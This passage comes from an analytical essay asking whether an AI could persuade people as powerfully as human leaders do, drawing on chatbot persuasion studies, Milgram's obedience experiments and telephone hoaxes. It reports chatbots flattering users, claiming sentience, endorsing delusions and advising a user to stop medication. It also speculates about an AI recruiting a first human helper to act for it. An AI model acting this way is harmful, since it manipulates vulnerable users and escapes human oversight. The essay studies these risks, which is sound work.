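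In person, a human persuader would also not have to type. Six typed messages of 54 words total about 320 words, while the AI's six total about 1,760. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so someone who talked for half of a 14-minute meeting would say about 1,050. If the AI is more persuasive because it gives more information, as Hackenburg and colleagues argue, speaking might close much of the gap even without rapport. That assumes the speaker can remember enough facts to fill the time and the listener can take them in.

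Text may also hide what skilled humans do best. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts. Hölbling and colleagues suggest that humans keep an advantage in emotional and relational cues, many of which a chat window would hide.

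Some evidence suggests that a human presence adds little to the persuasive effect of words. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one study in which political videos persuaded people only slightly better than text, and another in which skilled, nonjudgmental listening added nothing to persuasion over video. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Some participants watched a video of a human advocate arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, and others discussed the issue with a chatbot. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3. But the video lasted at most a minute and couldn't answer objections, while the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words and replied to whatever people said. Those differences might explain the chatbots'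 larger effect even if seeing a face makes an argument much more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared the results of their petition study with those of earlier experiments. They found that the AI's effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of other methods, including face-to-face canvassing. But the earlier experiments differed widely, and the AI had the advantage of talking to people who were paid to take part.

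The expert study seems to acknowledge the problem. The June version was titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, and the November revision added "in text-based dialogue" to the title. The paper lists face-to-face conversation first among its directions for future research.

### The missing experiment

Comparing an AI that persuades by text with a skilled human in the room, on the same issues and for the same length of time, would settle the practical question. To learn why one of them won, researchers would need two more groups. In one, the human would type, as in the existing studies. In the other, a human in the room would speak words that an AI supplied through an earpiece, as with Kokotajlo's coach. Comparing all four groups would separate the effect of the AI's words from the effect of someone's presence, and would show whether the two work better together.

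Everyone should agree to come to the same building before learning which group they are in, because people willing to meet a canvasser may differ from people willing only to open a chat window. Participants should give their ratings in private after the persuader has left, and again some months later. Otherwise, researchers might measure compliance instead of attitude change.

Cost shouldn't be the obstacle. At £140 an hour, a thousand 14-minute conversations would cost about £33,000 in canvassers' talking time, not counting travel and waiting.

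If the canvassers moved people by 7 points in person, as they did in text, presence would add nothing to this kind of persuasion. If they moved people by 25 points, the first view would be much stronger. The most interesting result would be about 13 points, because presence would then add about as much as all the canvasser's words, but an AI using only text would still match a professional in the room by providing more information. A safety argument depends on whether an AI can persuade people without a body, which could be true even if presence helps human persuaders.

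### Opinions and pence

Even if the AI clearly won that experiment, the result would apply only to opinions and small favours. The effects measured so far also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after the first three experiments, and 2,782 rated the policies a second time. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

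It would be unfair to expect more of a single chat, since cult leaders had years with their followers and Barnes's argument was about people who keep coming back. But repetition helps only if the subject comes up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that over eight weeks of ordinary use, a chatbot that covertly argued against people's views on universal basic income moved those views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. Openness may still be a disadvantage, since disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026).

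The sacrifices were also tiny, at most £1 per person in the donation experiment. AppcoUK raised an average of about £36.50 per donor in its ordinary fundraising for Save the Children, which is still a much smaller sacrifice than handing over one's savings.

In the petition study, the AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but it increased signatures mainly among people who did. An AI system trying to start a movement might therefore recruit its first human helper without converting anyone, by looking for people who already half agree and giving them a reason to act. This is easier to do in text than winning over an opponent, and a system with millions of users would have many candidates.

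Researchers can't ethically run an experiment to test whether such a person would then stay loyal even if it meant real sacrifice. No review board would let them try to talk volunteers into leaving their families, so the evidence has to come from people who became deeply attached to a chatbot on their own.

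## The case that being a known machine helps with some people

The third view is that knowing the persuader is a machine can make some listeners easier to persuade. People are guarded with other people because they may suspect them of bias, want to beat them in an argument or fear looking foolish in front of them. They may be less guarded when they talk to software.

Being a known machine could help with some people and some topics even if the label makes little difference on average. Boissin, Costello and Alonso found that an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about equally whether they called it an AI tool or a human expert. But the label's average effect would also be zero if it made half the audience move three points further and the other half three points less.

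### A source that seems to have no side

Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, ran four preregistered studies in which about 2,100 people read a message arguing against their own view. Everyone in a given study read the same message, but some believed it came from an AI and others believed it came from a human.

In the first study, on universal healthcare, participants rated ChatGPT as less biased than another participant (4.14 against 4.64), more informative (6.16 against 5.30) and less intent on persuading them (5.17 against 5.59). The second study replaced the other participant with a healthcare expert. Participants still rated ChatGPT as more informative (6.35 against 5.82), and the gap in perceived intent to persuade tripled from 0.42 to 1.28 points, apparently because people assume that an expert who writes to them about healthcare has an agenda.

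The other two studies measured how people responded to the message. In one, participants were more receptive to a message about vaccination, and more willing to share it and look for similar messages, if they thought it came from Google's chatbot Bard rather than a social media influencer. In the other, people who read a message on gun control felt warmer towards the other side if they attributed it to an AI rather than an advocacy group (40.5 versus 36.0 on a "feeling thermometer").

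Influencers and advocacy groups have obvious agendas, so these two results may reflect distrust of them as much as trust in AI. Lu and colleagues also describe their evidence on attitude change as preliminary, and people who are willing to hear the other side out may still disagree with it.

Tormala's explanation in Walsh (2025), *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, is that we dismiss people on the other side because we assume they are uninformed, biased and just trying to win. Tormala adds that the effect doesn't depend on whether the information is accurate. The assumption that AI has no agenda is wrong in the case that matters most here, where someone has built or instructed the system to persuade. A dishonest operator benefits from the assumption for as long as users hold it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, disclosing a chatbot's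 persuasive intent reduced its effect, perhaps because users stopped assuming it had no agenda.

Apparent neutrality could also strengthen what a user already believes. TechCentral.ie (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which a single exchange with an approving chatbot left people more convinced they were in the right. People expect a friend to take their side in a quarrel, but they may see the same approval from software as more impartial.

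In *Just the Facts* (2026), 584 people whose belief in a conspiracy theory fell after talking with an AI explained what had persuaded them. Most credited its facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise. Among 474 people whose belief did not fall, some complained that the AI wasn't trustworthy or objective, so being a machine can also make a persuader less convincing. These explanations are limited evidence about causes, because someone who lowered their guard because the source was software might remember only the facts.

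### Little point in arguing back

Counterarguing means producing objections, aloud or silently, while someone tries to persuade you. It protects your existing opinion, because every objection makes you think of another reason for holding it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) summarises experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung suggesting that people counterargue less with AI.

Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were chatting with an AI, and others believed they were chatting with another participant. In both cases, the replies came from a language model instructed to argue against the participant's initial position. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. They also changed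 their opinions more.

Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and don't expect to change an AI's. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many said AI couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded.

Three further experiments support this. In the first, participants who were told that the AI could change its mind argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank. The same happened in the second, where participants had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. In the third, participants read a message that they couldn't answer, and the AI again lost its relative advantage.

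The last result is somewhat at odds with the studies by Lu and colleagues, which also used one-way messages and found that people were more receptive to AI. But people can be receptive without changing their attitudes. Perhaps seeming neutral makes people more willing to listen to a machine, but changing their minds depends on a conversation in which they don't push back.

This advantage depends on users believing that arguing with a chatbot is pointless. They may stop believing this and argue more as they learn that chatbots often give way under pressure. It's also unclear whether the effect extends beyond topics like exercise. People who wouldn't bother to argue with software about morning workouts might well object if it told them to leave their family.

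### Nobody to be embarrassed in front of

A machine may also seem unable to think less of anyone. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014), in *It's only a computer*, had 239 people answer personal questions from an interviewer on a screen. Those who believed the interviewer was automated reported less fear of disclosing things and made less effort to look good than those who believed a person was controlling it. The first group also showed sadness more intensely.

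Later evidence is less clear, since people in the studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled disclosed about as much to machines as to humans. Machines may have an advantage only on subjects that people find embarrassing.

Losing an argument can be embarrassing too. The magazine Reason reported that people who debated either a human or GPT-4 online agreed with their opponent more when they believed it was an AI. The researchers speculated that conceding to a machine hurts the ego less. But they hadn't assigned these beliefs at random. Participants guessed what their opponent was, and they correctly identified the AI in three out of four cases. A well-organised argument might have made them both suspect an AI and change their minds.

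If people do confide more in machines, an AI persuader could use what they tell it to tailor its arguments. The gain would probably be small, because tailoring added less than one point in Hackenburg's experiments. It may matter more that people keep coming back to a machine they can tell anything, which gives it the time that Barnes thought human persuaders lack.

### Traits that predict who moves

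In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations with a language model. Each participant discussed climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety. After each conversation, they rated how strongly they held their original view and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

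The strongest predictor of self-reported opinion change was participants' general trust in language models, which they rated before they started talking. People who were agreeable, extraverted or high in "need for cognition" (the enjoyment of effortful thinking) also reported more change.

The paper's title overstates the findings. Participants' conviction in their original views stayed mostly stable over the four weeks, even among many who said their opinions had changed. Carrillo and colleagues accept that the self-reports may measure a feeling of having been influenced more than a lasting change of belief. They also compared AI systems only with each other, so the results can't show that the same people would have resisted a human.

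*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested 407 people in the UK on a fictional decision about flood barriers. Participants read a recommendation from experts to set aside money for risks, decided whether to approve it, and then questioned an AI assistant that argued against the experts. Between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the recommendation changed their decision, depending on the assistant's style. Only 9.5% of those who had rejected it switched to approving it.

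Participants who rated themselves as more familiar with AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow its argument when deciding. An earlier abstract of *Personalized to Persuade*, based on 380 participants, also described them as more persuaded. The current analysis doesn't support that, because it found no reliable link between familiarity and how much confidence people lost in the experts (p = 0.22).

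Yazan and colleagues offer two untested explanations for the remaining result. People who consider themselves AI-literate may overrate their ability to judge AI advice, or they may follow it strategically without thinking highly of the system. Participants also rated their own literacy, which matters because in research that used objective tests, people with lower AI literacy were more receptive.

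*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) also found that participants noticed an assistant was personalising its case to them, but that noticing did little to make them resist. Those who considered themselves experts in the subject were persuaded less, although the paper advises caution about this result. If it holds up, knowing the subject may protect people better than knowing about AI, because they can check the argument against what they already know.

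### Trust in assistants that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people have nothing to check advice against. Students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an "advisor", which was in fact GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. The instructions warned students that the advisor might be wrong.

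When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, they adjusted their trust. In the final conversation, the model that had always been right persuaded 95% of students, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. In a second experiment without this feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%, so four wrong answers in a row made almost no difference.

The students were unsure about those final questions. In a third experiment, the model had to talk students out of a correct answer that they held with 95% confidence on average. With feedback, it succeeded 67% of the time if it had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the success rates were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

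| Questions in the final conversation | Feedback after each answer? | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Trust in the advisor mostly started high and fell only when students saw evidence of mistakes, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected it to build up as the advisor proved itself. Even after seeing mistakes, students couldn't tell why the advisor was wrong, and they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7.

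A fourth experiment complicates what looks like good evidence for the third view. Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisors, without telling participants which they had. The AI won agreement in 83% of conversations and the humans in 65%. Of the people who talked to the AI, 94% recognised it as one. If being a known machine had caused the advantage, the nine people who mistook it for a human should have been harder to persuade. They were persuaded more often, but nine people are too few to support a conclusion. About half of those with a human advisor thought they were talking to an AI, which made no detectable difference to how often they were persuaded.

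The AI's lead therefore probably came mostly from what it wrote, and its messages were about four times as long as the humans'. But a good record helped the AI more than it helped human advisors. In the final conversation, an AI that had always been right won agreement 90% of the time, against 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%.

In the experiments, people with a high need for cognition resisted best, which seems to contradict Carrillo and colleagues. But the two projects measured different things. People who enjoy thinking may be more willing to say that a conversation changed their opinion, but harder to talk into a wrong answer about physics. Across the experiments, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success.

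### Oracles, companions and spiritual guides

Someone who asks a chatbot whether life has a hidden purpose will never find out whether the answer was correct. Jones's results suggest that misplaced trust would last longest on questions like this. Only a small share of users treat chatbots as authorities on such questions, or as partners.

OpenAI published the most direct estimates in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. In a given week, about 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and count.

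Anthropic's figures for its own chatbot, Claude, are also low. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classified 2.9% of conversations as emotional or personal, and companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe potential for this in fewer than one in a thousand. In some of the worrying conversations, Claude endorsed a user's belief in a persecution plot or a grand personal destiny. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion.

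A risk that is low per conversation can still be high per person. Someone who has three conversations a day has over a thousand in a year. If the risk were spread evenly, a rate of one in a thousand would give each such user about one bad conversation a year. In practice, the risk is probably concentrated in a small group of users who have many bad conversations.

Journalists have documented what can happen in that group. In 2025, *The New York Times* described Eugene Torres, an accountant who had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before asking it about the theory that we live in a simulation. ChatGPT told him he could break out of a false world. On its advice, he stopped taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and cut back on contact with friends and family. This comes closer to lasting commitment than anything in the experiments, since he gave up things that mattered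 to him.

The same newspaper reported on Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto who spent about 300 hours over three weeks discussing what ChatGPT assured him was a mathematical breakthrough. He asked ChatGPT more than fifty times whether the discovery was real, and stopped believing in it after consulting another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Brooks was looking for the feedback that Jones's students needed, but until he tried Gemini, he had been asking the chatbot that misled him.

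Accounts of spiritual guidance are harder to check, because many come from relatives. *Rolling Stone* reported in May 2025 on people whose partners believed that ChatGPT was revealing cosmic truths to them or had given them a sacred mission. The evidence on companions is somewhat more systematic. *"My Boyfriend is AI"* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 popular posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Of these posts, 10.2% described a relationship that had begun by accident, while the person was using a chatbot for something else, and 6.5% described one that the person had set out to find. People who post in such a community aren't typical of users in general, so these figures don't measure how common the relationships are.

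A small share of users can still be a large group. Users demanded GPT-4o's return in 2025, but when OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. On a service of ChatGPT's size, that is hundreds of thousands of people.

### Whether these users were already vulnerable

The obvious objection is that people who develop delusions about a chatbot would have developed them anyway, and OpenAI's figures can't rule this out. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia affects roughly 0.4% of adults. If ChatGPT's users resembled the general population, over three million of them would have the illness, far more than the 560,000 who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week. The measures differ, since many people with schizophrenia have no symptoms in a given week or don't mention them to a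 chatbot. But the comparison shows that one would expect a number like OpenAI's even if ChatGPT had never made anybody ill.

The individual cases are mixed. Torres and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality, but he was emotionally fragile after a breakup. *The New York Times* described Brooks as otherwise sane. Journalists look for striking stories, so a handful of cases can show that this happens to people without a known illness but can't show how often.

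Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and people who trusted it more tended to become more dependent. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the conversation topics, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

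Better evidence would come from comparing the rate of new psychosis cases among heavy chatbot users with the rate among similar people who don't use chatbots. Even if the rates were the same, chatbots might still affect what people do. A man who would have become delusional anyway might have kept taking his medication if he hadn't read a chatbot's advice to stop.

Prior vulnerability is also a weak objection to using the record of human persuaders. Cults don't recruit a random sample either, and someone who has just lost a partner or a job may be more open to a new group. A leader whose followers were vulnerable when they joined still influenced them.

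### Trusting a machine and trusting a person

The third view covers only trust that people give *because* the persuader is a machine. Much of the attachment to chatbots seems instead to arise because the user has come to see the system as someone who cares about them. That trust fits the second view better, since words have produced the impression of a person.

Torres began with the first kind. He thought of ChatGPT as a powerful search engine with access to more knowledge than any human could have. Users with an AI boyfriend or girlfriend seem to have the second kind. Brooks had some of both. He relied on ChatGPT as a mathematical authority but also named it Lawrence.

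Yazan and colleagues measured something close to this distinction, between trust in the assistant's competence and emotional trust. Participants with more trust in its competence lost more confidence in the experts, while those with more emotional trust lost less. The plain assistant was also the most persuasive. Adding either praise and emojis or explanations based on the user's job or hobbies reduced its effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, so seeming like a friend didn't help with a one-off question about a flood budget. However, the researchers measured trust only after participants had made their decisions, so it may have been a result of persuasion as well as a cause. An emotional bond also had little chance to matter in a single conversation about a fictional city.

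In longer relationships the two kinds of trust are harder to separate. Carrillo and colleagues found that people who trusted language models more also perceived them as more human. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) examined more than 390,000 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in about a fifth of their messages. These claims and declarations of romantic interest were more common in longer conversations. Because everyone in the sample reported harm, the study can't show how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

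These logs and the Reddit posts suggest that users first trust a chatbot as a well-informed tool and later come to feel that it is a person. Being a machine might then help a persuader most at the beginning, when users would be suspicious of a human stranger. Zhou found that people feel they owe machines little, which would put the chatbot at a disadvantage later on unless the user had stopped thinking of it as a mere machine.

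A reminder that the system is an AI should weaken trust that depends on mistaking it for a human. There is no obvious reason for the reminder to weaken the trust of users who see the AI as a neutral, knowledgeable machine, and it could even strengthen it. The reminder also doesn't contradict the belief that the AI is conscious, as Blake Lemoine believed of LaMDA, or that it has access to sacred knowledge.

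## Whether being in the room makes people comply

Physical presence is the easiest of the four factors to isolate. Since the 1960s, psychologists have compared in-person and remote requests to do things ranging from filling in a form to hurting a stranger. Nearly all of their evidence is about compliance. Very little is about whether people changed their minds, and almost none is about loyalty.

### Milgram's orders by telephone

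In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram tested how far ordinary people would go in hurting someone when ordered to. Forty men from around New Haven came to his laboratory for what they believed was a study of memory. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher", while an accountant whom Milgram had trained for the part played the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room. The teacher then read out a memory test and punished each wrong answer with an electric shock from a panel of 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts. Each shock had to be one step stronger than the last. The shocks were fake, though Milgram thought hardly anyone realised this. The learner pounded on the wall at 300 and 315 volts and was silent after that.

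If a teacher balked, the experimenter had four prompts to use in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." Yale psychology students who read a description of the procedure predicted, on average, that 1.2% of people would go to 450 volts. In fact, 26 of the 40 men (65%) did. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered, and 14 of the 40 broke into nervous laughter. They seem to have obeyed without coming to think it was right.

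In a later version, the experimenter gave the first instructions in person, then left the laboratory and gave the rest by telephone. Nine of 40 people went to the end, compared with 26 of 40 when he sat a few feet away. The telephone figure is 22.5%, though textbooks often give it as 20.5%.

Milgram also noticed that when the experimenter gave orders by telephone, some people gave weaker shocks than he had ordered while assuring him that they were raising the voltage. When someone refused an order over the phone, the experimenter could often get that person to continue by returning to the room.

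The cheating suggests that presence works partly through surveillance. Someone standing beside you can see whether you have done as you were told. An AI persuader can do this without a body if it has access to the user's screen or camera. Surveillance is a weaker explanation for the effect of the experimenter's return, because those people had refused openly and had nothing to hide. Facing him again seems to have made refusal harder, although he also had a second chance to insist.

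### What the other conditions add

Forty people is a small sample, but Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled 21 of them in *Meta-Milgram*, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% obeyed to the end. The rate was 46% when the experimenter stayed in the room and 33% in the four conditions where he left.

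Those conditions also differed in other ways, so Haslam and colleagues coded each one on 14 features and estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. They estimated that the experimenter's absence cut the odds of full obedience to about a third. Starting from a 65% obedience rate, that would lower the rate to about 37%, which is still a large drop, though smaller than the drop to 22.5% in the telephone condition.

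The estimate is smaller partly because the four "absent" conditions differed a lot from one another. In two of them, an actor posing as another participant stayed in the room and took over some of the experimenter's role. The table compares these four conditions with two in which the experimenter was present.

| Milgram's name for the condition | Where the experimenter was | Who set the shock level | Obeyed to 450 volts |
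|---|---|---|---|
| Voice feedback | In the room | The experimenter | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| No experimenter | Away, giving orders by telephone | The experimenter | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Authority from afar | Away, having left recorded instructions | The experimenter | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Teacher in charge | Away | An apparent fellow participant whom he had put in charge | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Peer authority | Away | The teacher, while a fellow participant suggested raising it | 4 of 20 (20%) |
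| Carte blanche | In the room | The teacher | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

People obeyed a recording more often than a live voice on the telephone, which is odd because a recording can't answer objections. With 40 people in each group, the difference could well be due to chance. The combined obedience rate was 30%, about half the rate with the experimenter present.

The "teacher in charge" result matters more for AI. The scientist had left, and the person giving orders had no more expertise than the participant, but 11 of 20 people still obeyed. With so few participants, the true rate could be well below or well above 55%. Still, the result suggests that an authority who leaves the room can keep much of his influence by having someone else stay to give the orders. An AI persuader with one willing human helper would be in a similar position.

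Explicit orders made more difference than the experimenter's presence. In the three conditions where nobody told the teacher to increase the shocks, 12% went to the end, compared with 49% in the other conditions. In the "carte blanche" condition, the experimenter stayed in the room for the whole session but let teachers choose the shock level, and only one in 40 chose the maximum, so his presence without orders had almost no effect. When he gave orders only by telephone or on tape, three people in ten still obeyed.

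Most people also stopped obeying when someone in the room disagreed. When two fellow teachers (both actors) refused to go on, only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end. When one of two experimenters called for a halt, 4 of 20 continued to the end. A single objection from someone in the room can therefore reduce obedience about as much as the authority's leaving does. Users often talk to a chatbot with nobody else there to object, which may partly offset the influence it loses by not being physically present.

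Haslam and colleagues also warn that many participants seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, and Milgram's own notes suggest that some conditions were hard to take seriously. They add that tape recordings show the experimenter often went well beyond the four prompts in his script. Neither problem is obviously connected to distance, but both make the exact percentages less reliable than they look.

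### Moving the experimenter and the learner separately

Milgram ran his conditions one after another over ten months, so something other than distance may have differed between them. Dolinski and Grzyb avoided this problem in 2024 by varying distance within one experiment. They randomly assigned 160 people to four groups of 40, one for each combination of the experimenter and the learner being inside or outside the participant's room. Milgram had never tested the combination with the learner inside and the experimenter outside. For ethical reasons, the session ended once a participant had pressed the tenth button, marked 150 volts.

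With the experimenter in the room, 69 of 80 people obeyed every order, according to Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024). With the experimenter elsewhere, 59 of 80 did. The learner's presence had the opposite effect: 57 of 80 people obeyed fully with the learner beside them and 70 of 80 with the learner out of sight. (The first pair of figures adds up to 128 obedient people and the second to 127, so one count is off by one.)

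In Dolinski and Grzyb's study, the experimenter's presence raised obedience from 74% to 86%, a much smaller effect than Milgram's. A gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in twenty. But the design made a large gap unlikely. The study stopped at 150 volts, the point where the learner first demanded to be let out in most of Milgram's versions and where many people start to refuse. Even when absent, the experimenter was only in the next room. The study is better evidence that distance has some effect than of how large the effect is when the stakes rise.

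Dolinski and Grzyb explain obedience as a choice between two unpleasant options. Participants don't want to hurt the learner, but they also don't want to let down the experimenter, who has put time into the study and has just paid them. They tend to spare whoever is in front of them. If this is right, presence works by making a person's disappointment hard to ignore. A machine in the room might not have the full effect, since people feel less guilt towards machines, though experiments on obedience to robots are a better test of that.

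This explanation also means that the victim's location matters about as much as the persuader's, which fits Milgram's results. When teachers could hear the learner through the wall, 25 of 40 obeyed to the end. That fell to 16 when the learner was in the same room, and to 12 when the teacher had to hold the learner's hand on a metal plate. Much of what an AI persuader might ask for, such as moving money or copying a file, hurts people the user never sees. The AI would lose the advantage of being present, but the user would also not be restrained by the victim's presence. In Milgram's telephone condition, though, the learner was already out of sight, and more than three-quarters of people still refused to go to the end.

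### Asking strangers for a favour

In *Ask in Person*, Roghanizad and Bohns (2016) had 45 students each ask ten strangers at their university to fill in a personality questionnaire. Some students approached people on campus, and others emailed addresses from the university directory. Both groups used nearly the same script and predicted that about half the strangers would agree. On average, 7.15 out of 10 agreed in person, compared with 0.21 out of 10 by email.

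That makes a request in person 34 times as effective. Journalists often quote this figure, but it rests on very few people. Nineteen students sent the emails, and the average of 0.21 means that about four of 190 recipients filled in the questionnaire. Four more responses would have halved the ratio. The email group was small because the university's ethics board stopped that part of the study early, worried that students were spamming other students.

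A bigger problem with reading the ratio as the effect of presence is that the comparison counts people who never read the email as refusals. Someone walking across campus can't fail to notice a student holding out a questionnaire, but a person can easily miss an email or delete it unread because it looks like spam. If only a fifth of the recipients read the message, 4 of 38 readers would have agreed, or about 11%, and the gap would shrink from 34-fold to about sevenfold. Roghanizad and Bohns didn't measure how many people opened the emails, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Roghanizad told Western News that people ignore such emails because the sender hasn't built any initial trust.

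Their second experiment comes closer to comparing people who were paying attention. Everyone first agreed to fill in a short questionnaire for a dollar, and was then asked to correct the grammar in a document for free. In person, an average of 5.43 out of 7 people (78%) agreed to the second request, compared with 2.43 (35%) by email. The email figure covers only the 44 people who completed the paid questionnaire, out of 210 who had received the message. Among people who were paying attention, asking in person worked a little over twice as well as asking by email, while Milgram's ratio between the room and the telephone was just under three.

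Roghanizad and Bohns also asked people why they had said yes or no. Those who met the requester reported more trust than those who were emailed (5.66 versus 4.37) and more empathy (4.63 versus 3.96). They also said refusing would feel more uncomfortable, though that difference was smaller (3.35 versus 2.98). So the emails may have failed mainly because they came from strangers. A stranger's email is a poor model for an assistant someone has used daily for a year, because the assistant has had time to earn trust, though it would still lack whatever makes it awkward to refuse a person face to face.

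Trust can't be the whole explanation, because people also do better when they ask their friends in person. *For best results, ask in person instead of over Zoom* (2021) describes a follow-up by Roghanizad and Bohns in which 490 people made 1,490 requests for help proofreading half a page of text. In one part, participants asked five friends through different channels. Asking in person worked best, email and text worked worst, and phone and video calls fell in between. As in the first study, people expected the channel to matter much less than it did.

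Video had no clear advantage over a voice call, which suggests that seeing a face isn't the main reason people comply in person. Perhaps a voice is enough to make the other person feel real, and being there in person adds something a camera doesn't convey, such as the awkwardness of staying in the room after saying no. If so, a chatbot might gain a good deal by speaking aloud but rather little by showing a face on a screen.

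### Orders from a voice on the telephone

A series of hoaxes in the United States shows that some people will do terrible things for a distant voice, though Milgram's telephone condition might suggest that this is rare. Between 1994 and 2004, a man posing as a police officer telephoned fast food restaurants and persuaded managers to detain employees and subject them to degrading searches. Some of the calls led to serious assaults. The Court of Appeals of Kentucky's *McDonald's Corp. v. Ogborn* (2009) put the number of successful calls at more than thirty for McDonald's restaurants alone. Detectives attributed at least 70 to the same caller, in as many as 30 states, according to WHAS11, a television station in Louisville. A jury acquitted the only man tried for the call in the *Ogborn* case, so nobody has proved who made it or whether one person made them all.

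In the Kentucky case, in April 2004, the caller told an assistant manager at a McDonald's that one of her employees had stolen a purse, and stayed on the line for most of the next three hours. The assistant manager did what he asked. When he wanted a man to guard the employee, she fetched a cook, who spoke to the caller for several minutes, told the assistant manager that it was unacceptable, and went back to work. The caller then had her bring in her fiancé, who obeyed the caller and later went to prison for what he did. Finally, a maintenance worker took the telephone, and he and some colleagues realised that the call was a fraud.

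Four people took the telephone and heard what the caller wanted them to do, and two of them obeyed. The cook's refusal barely slowed the caller down, because he needed a man in the room and could use someone other than the cook.

He also soon relied on physical presence. The court found that the employee faced the real authority of her supervisors as well as the false authority of the police. She had lost her clothes and her telephone, believed the door was locked, and always had someone between her and the exit. The caller couldn't have done that to her by telephone alone, but he only had to persuade one manager, who then supplied the physical presence he lacked. The first person an AI persuader recruits could do the same for it.

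These incidents show that distant orders can lead to grave harm, but not how often they do. Restaurants that hung up had little reason to report the call, so the record contains the successes and hardly any of the failures. Seventy successes could come from 140 calls or from 7,000, which would mean a success rate of 50% or 1%. To match the success rate of Milgram's experimenter by telephone, the caller would have needed about 311 calls, or roughly three a month for nine years. One man with a telephone card could easily have made more calls than that, so his success rate could have been much lower.

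Pretending to be a policeman helped the caller, and an AI persuader that users know to be a machine couldn't do the same without lying about what it is. It also helped that restaurant staff didn't know about the earlier calls. McDonald's legal department did know, and the court accepted evidence that warning the staff would have prevented more of them.

A few experiments on telephone orders do count the people who didn't comply. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 hospital nurses and order twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. Twenty-one of them set out to give it before a researcher stepped in. In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test with a drug that nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 complied. Both groups received their orders by telephone, so the difference between 95%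 and 11% can't come from presence. It probably comes from what the nurses knew and whom they could ask, which may matter more than whether the person giving the order is present.

### Canvassers on the doorstep and on the telephone

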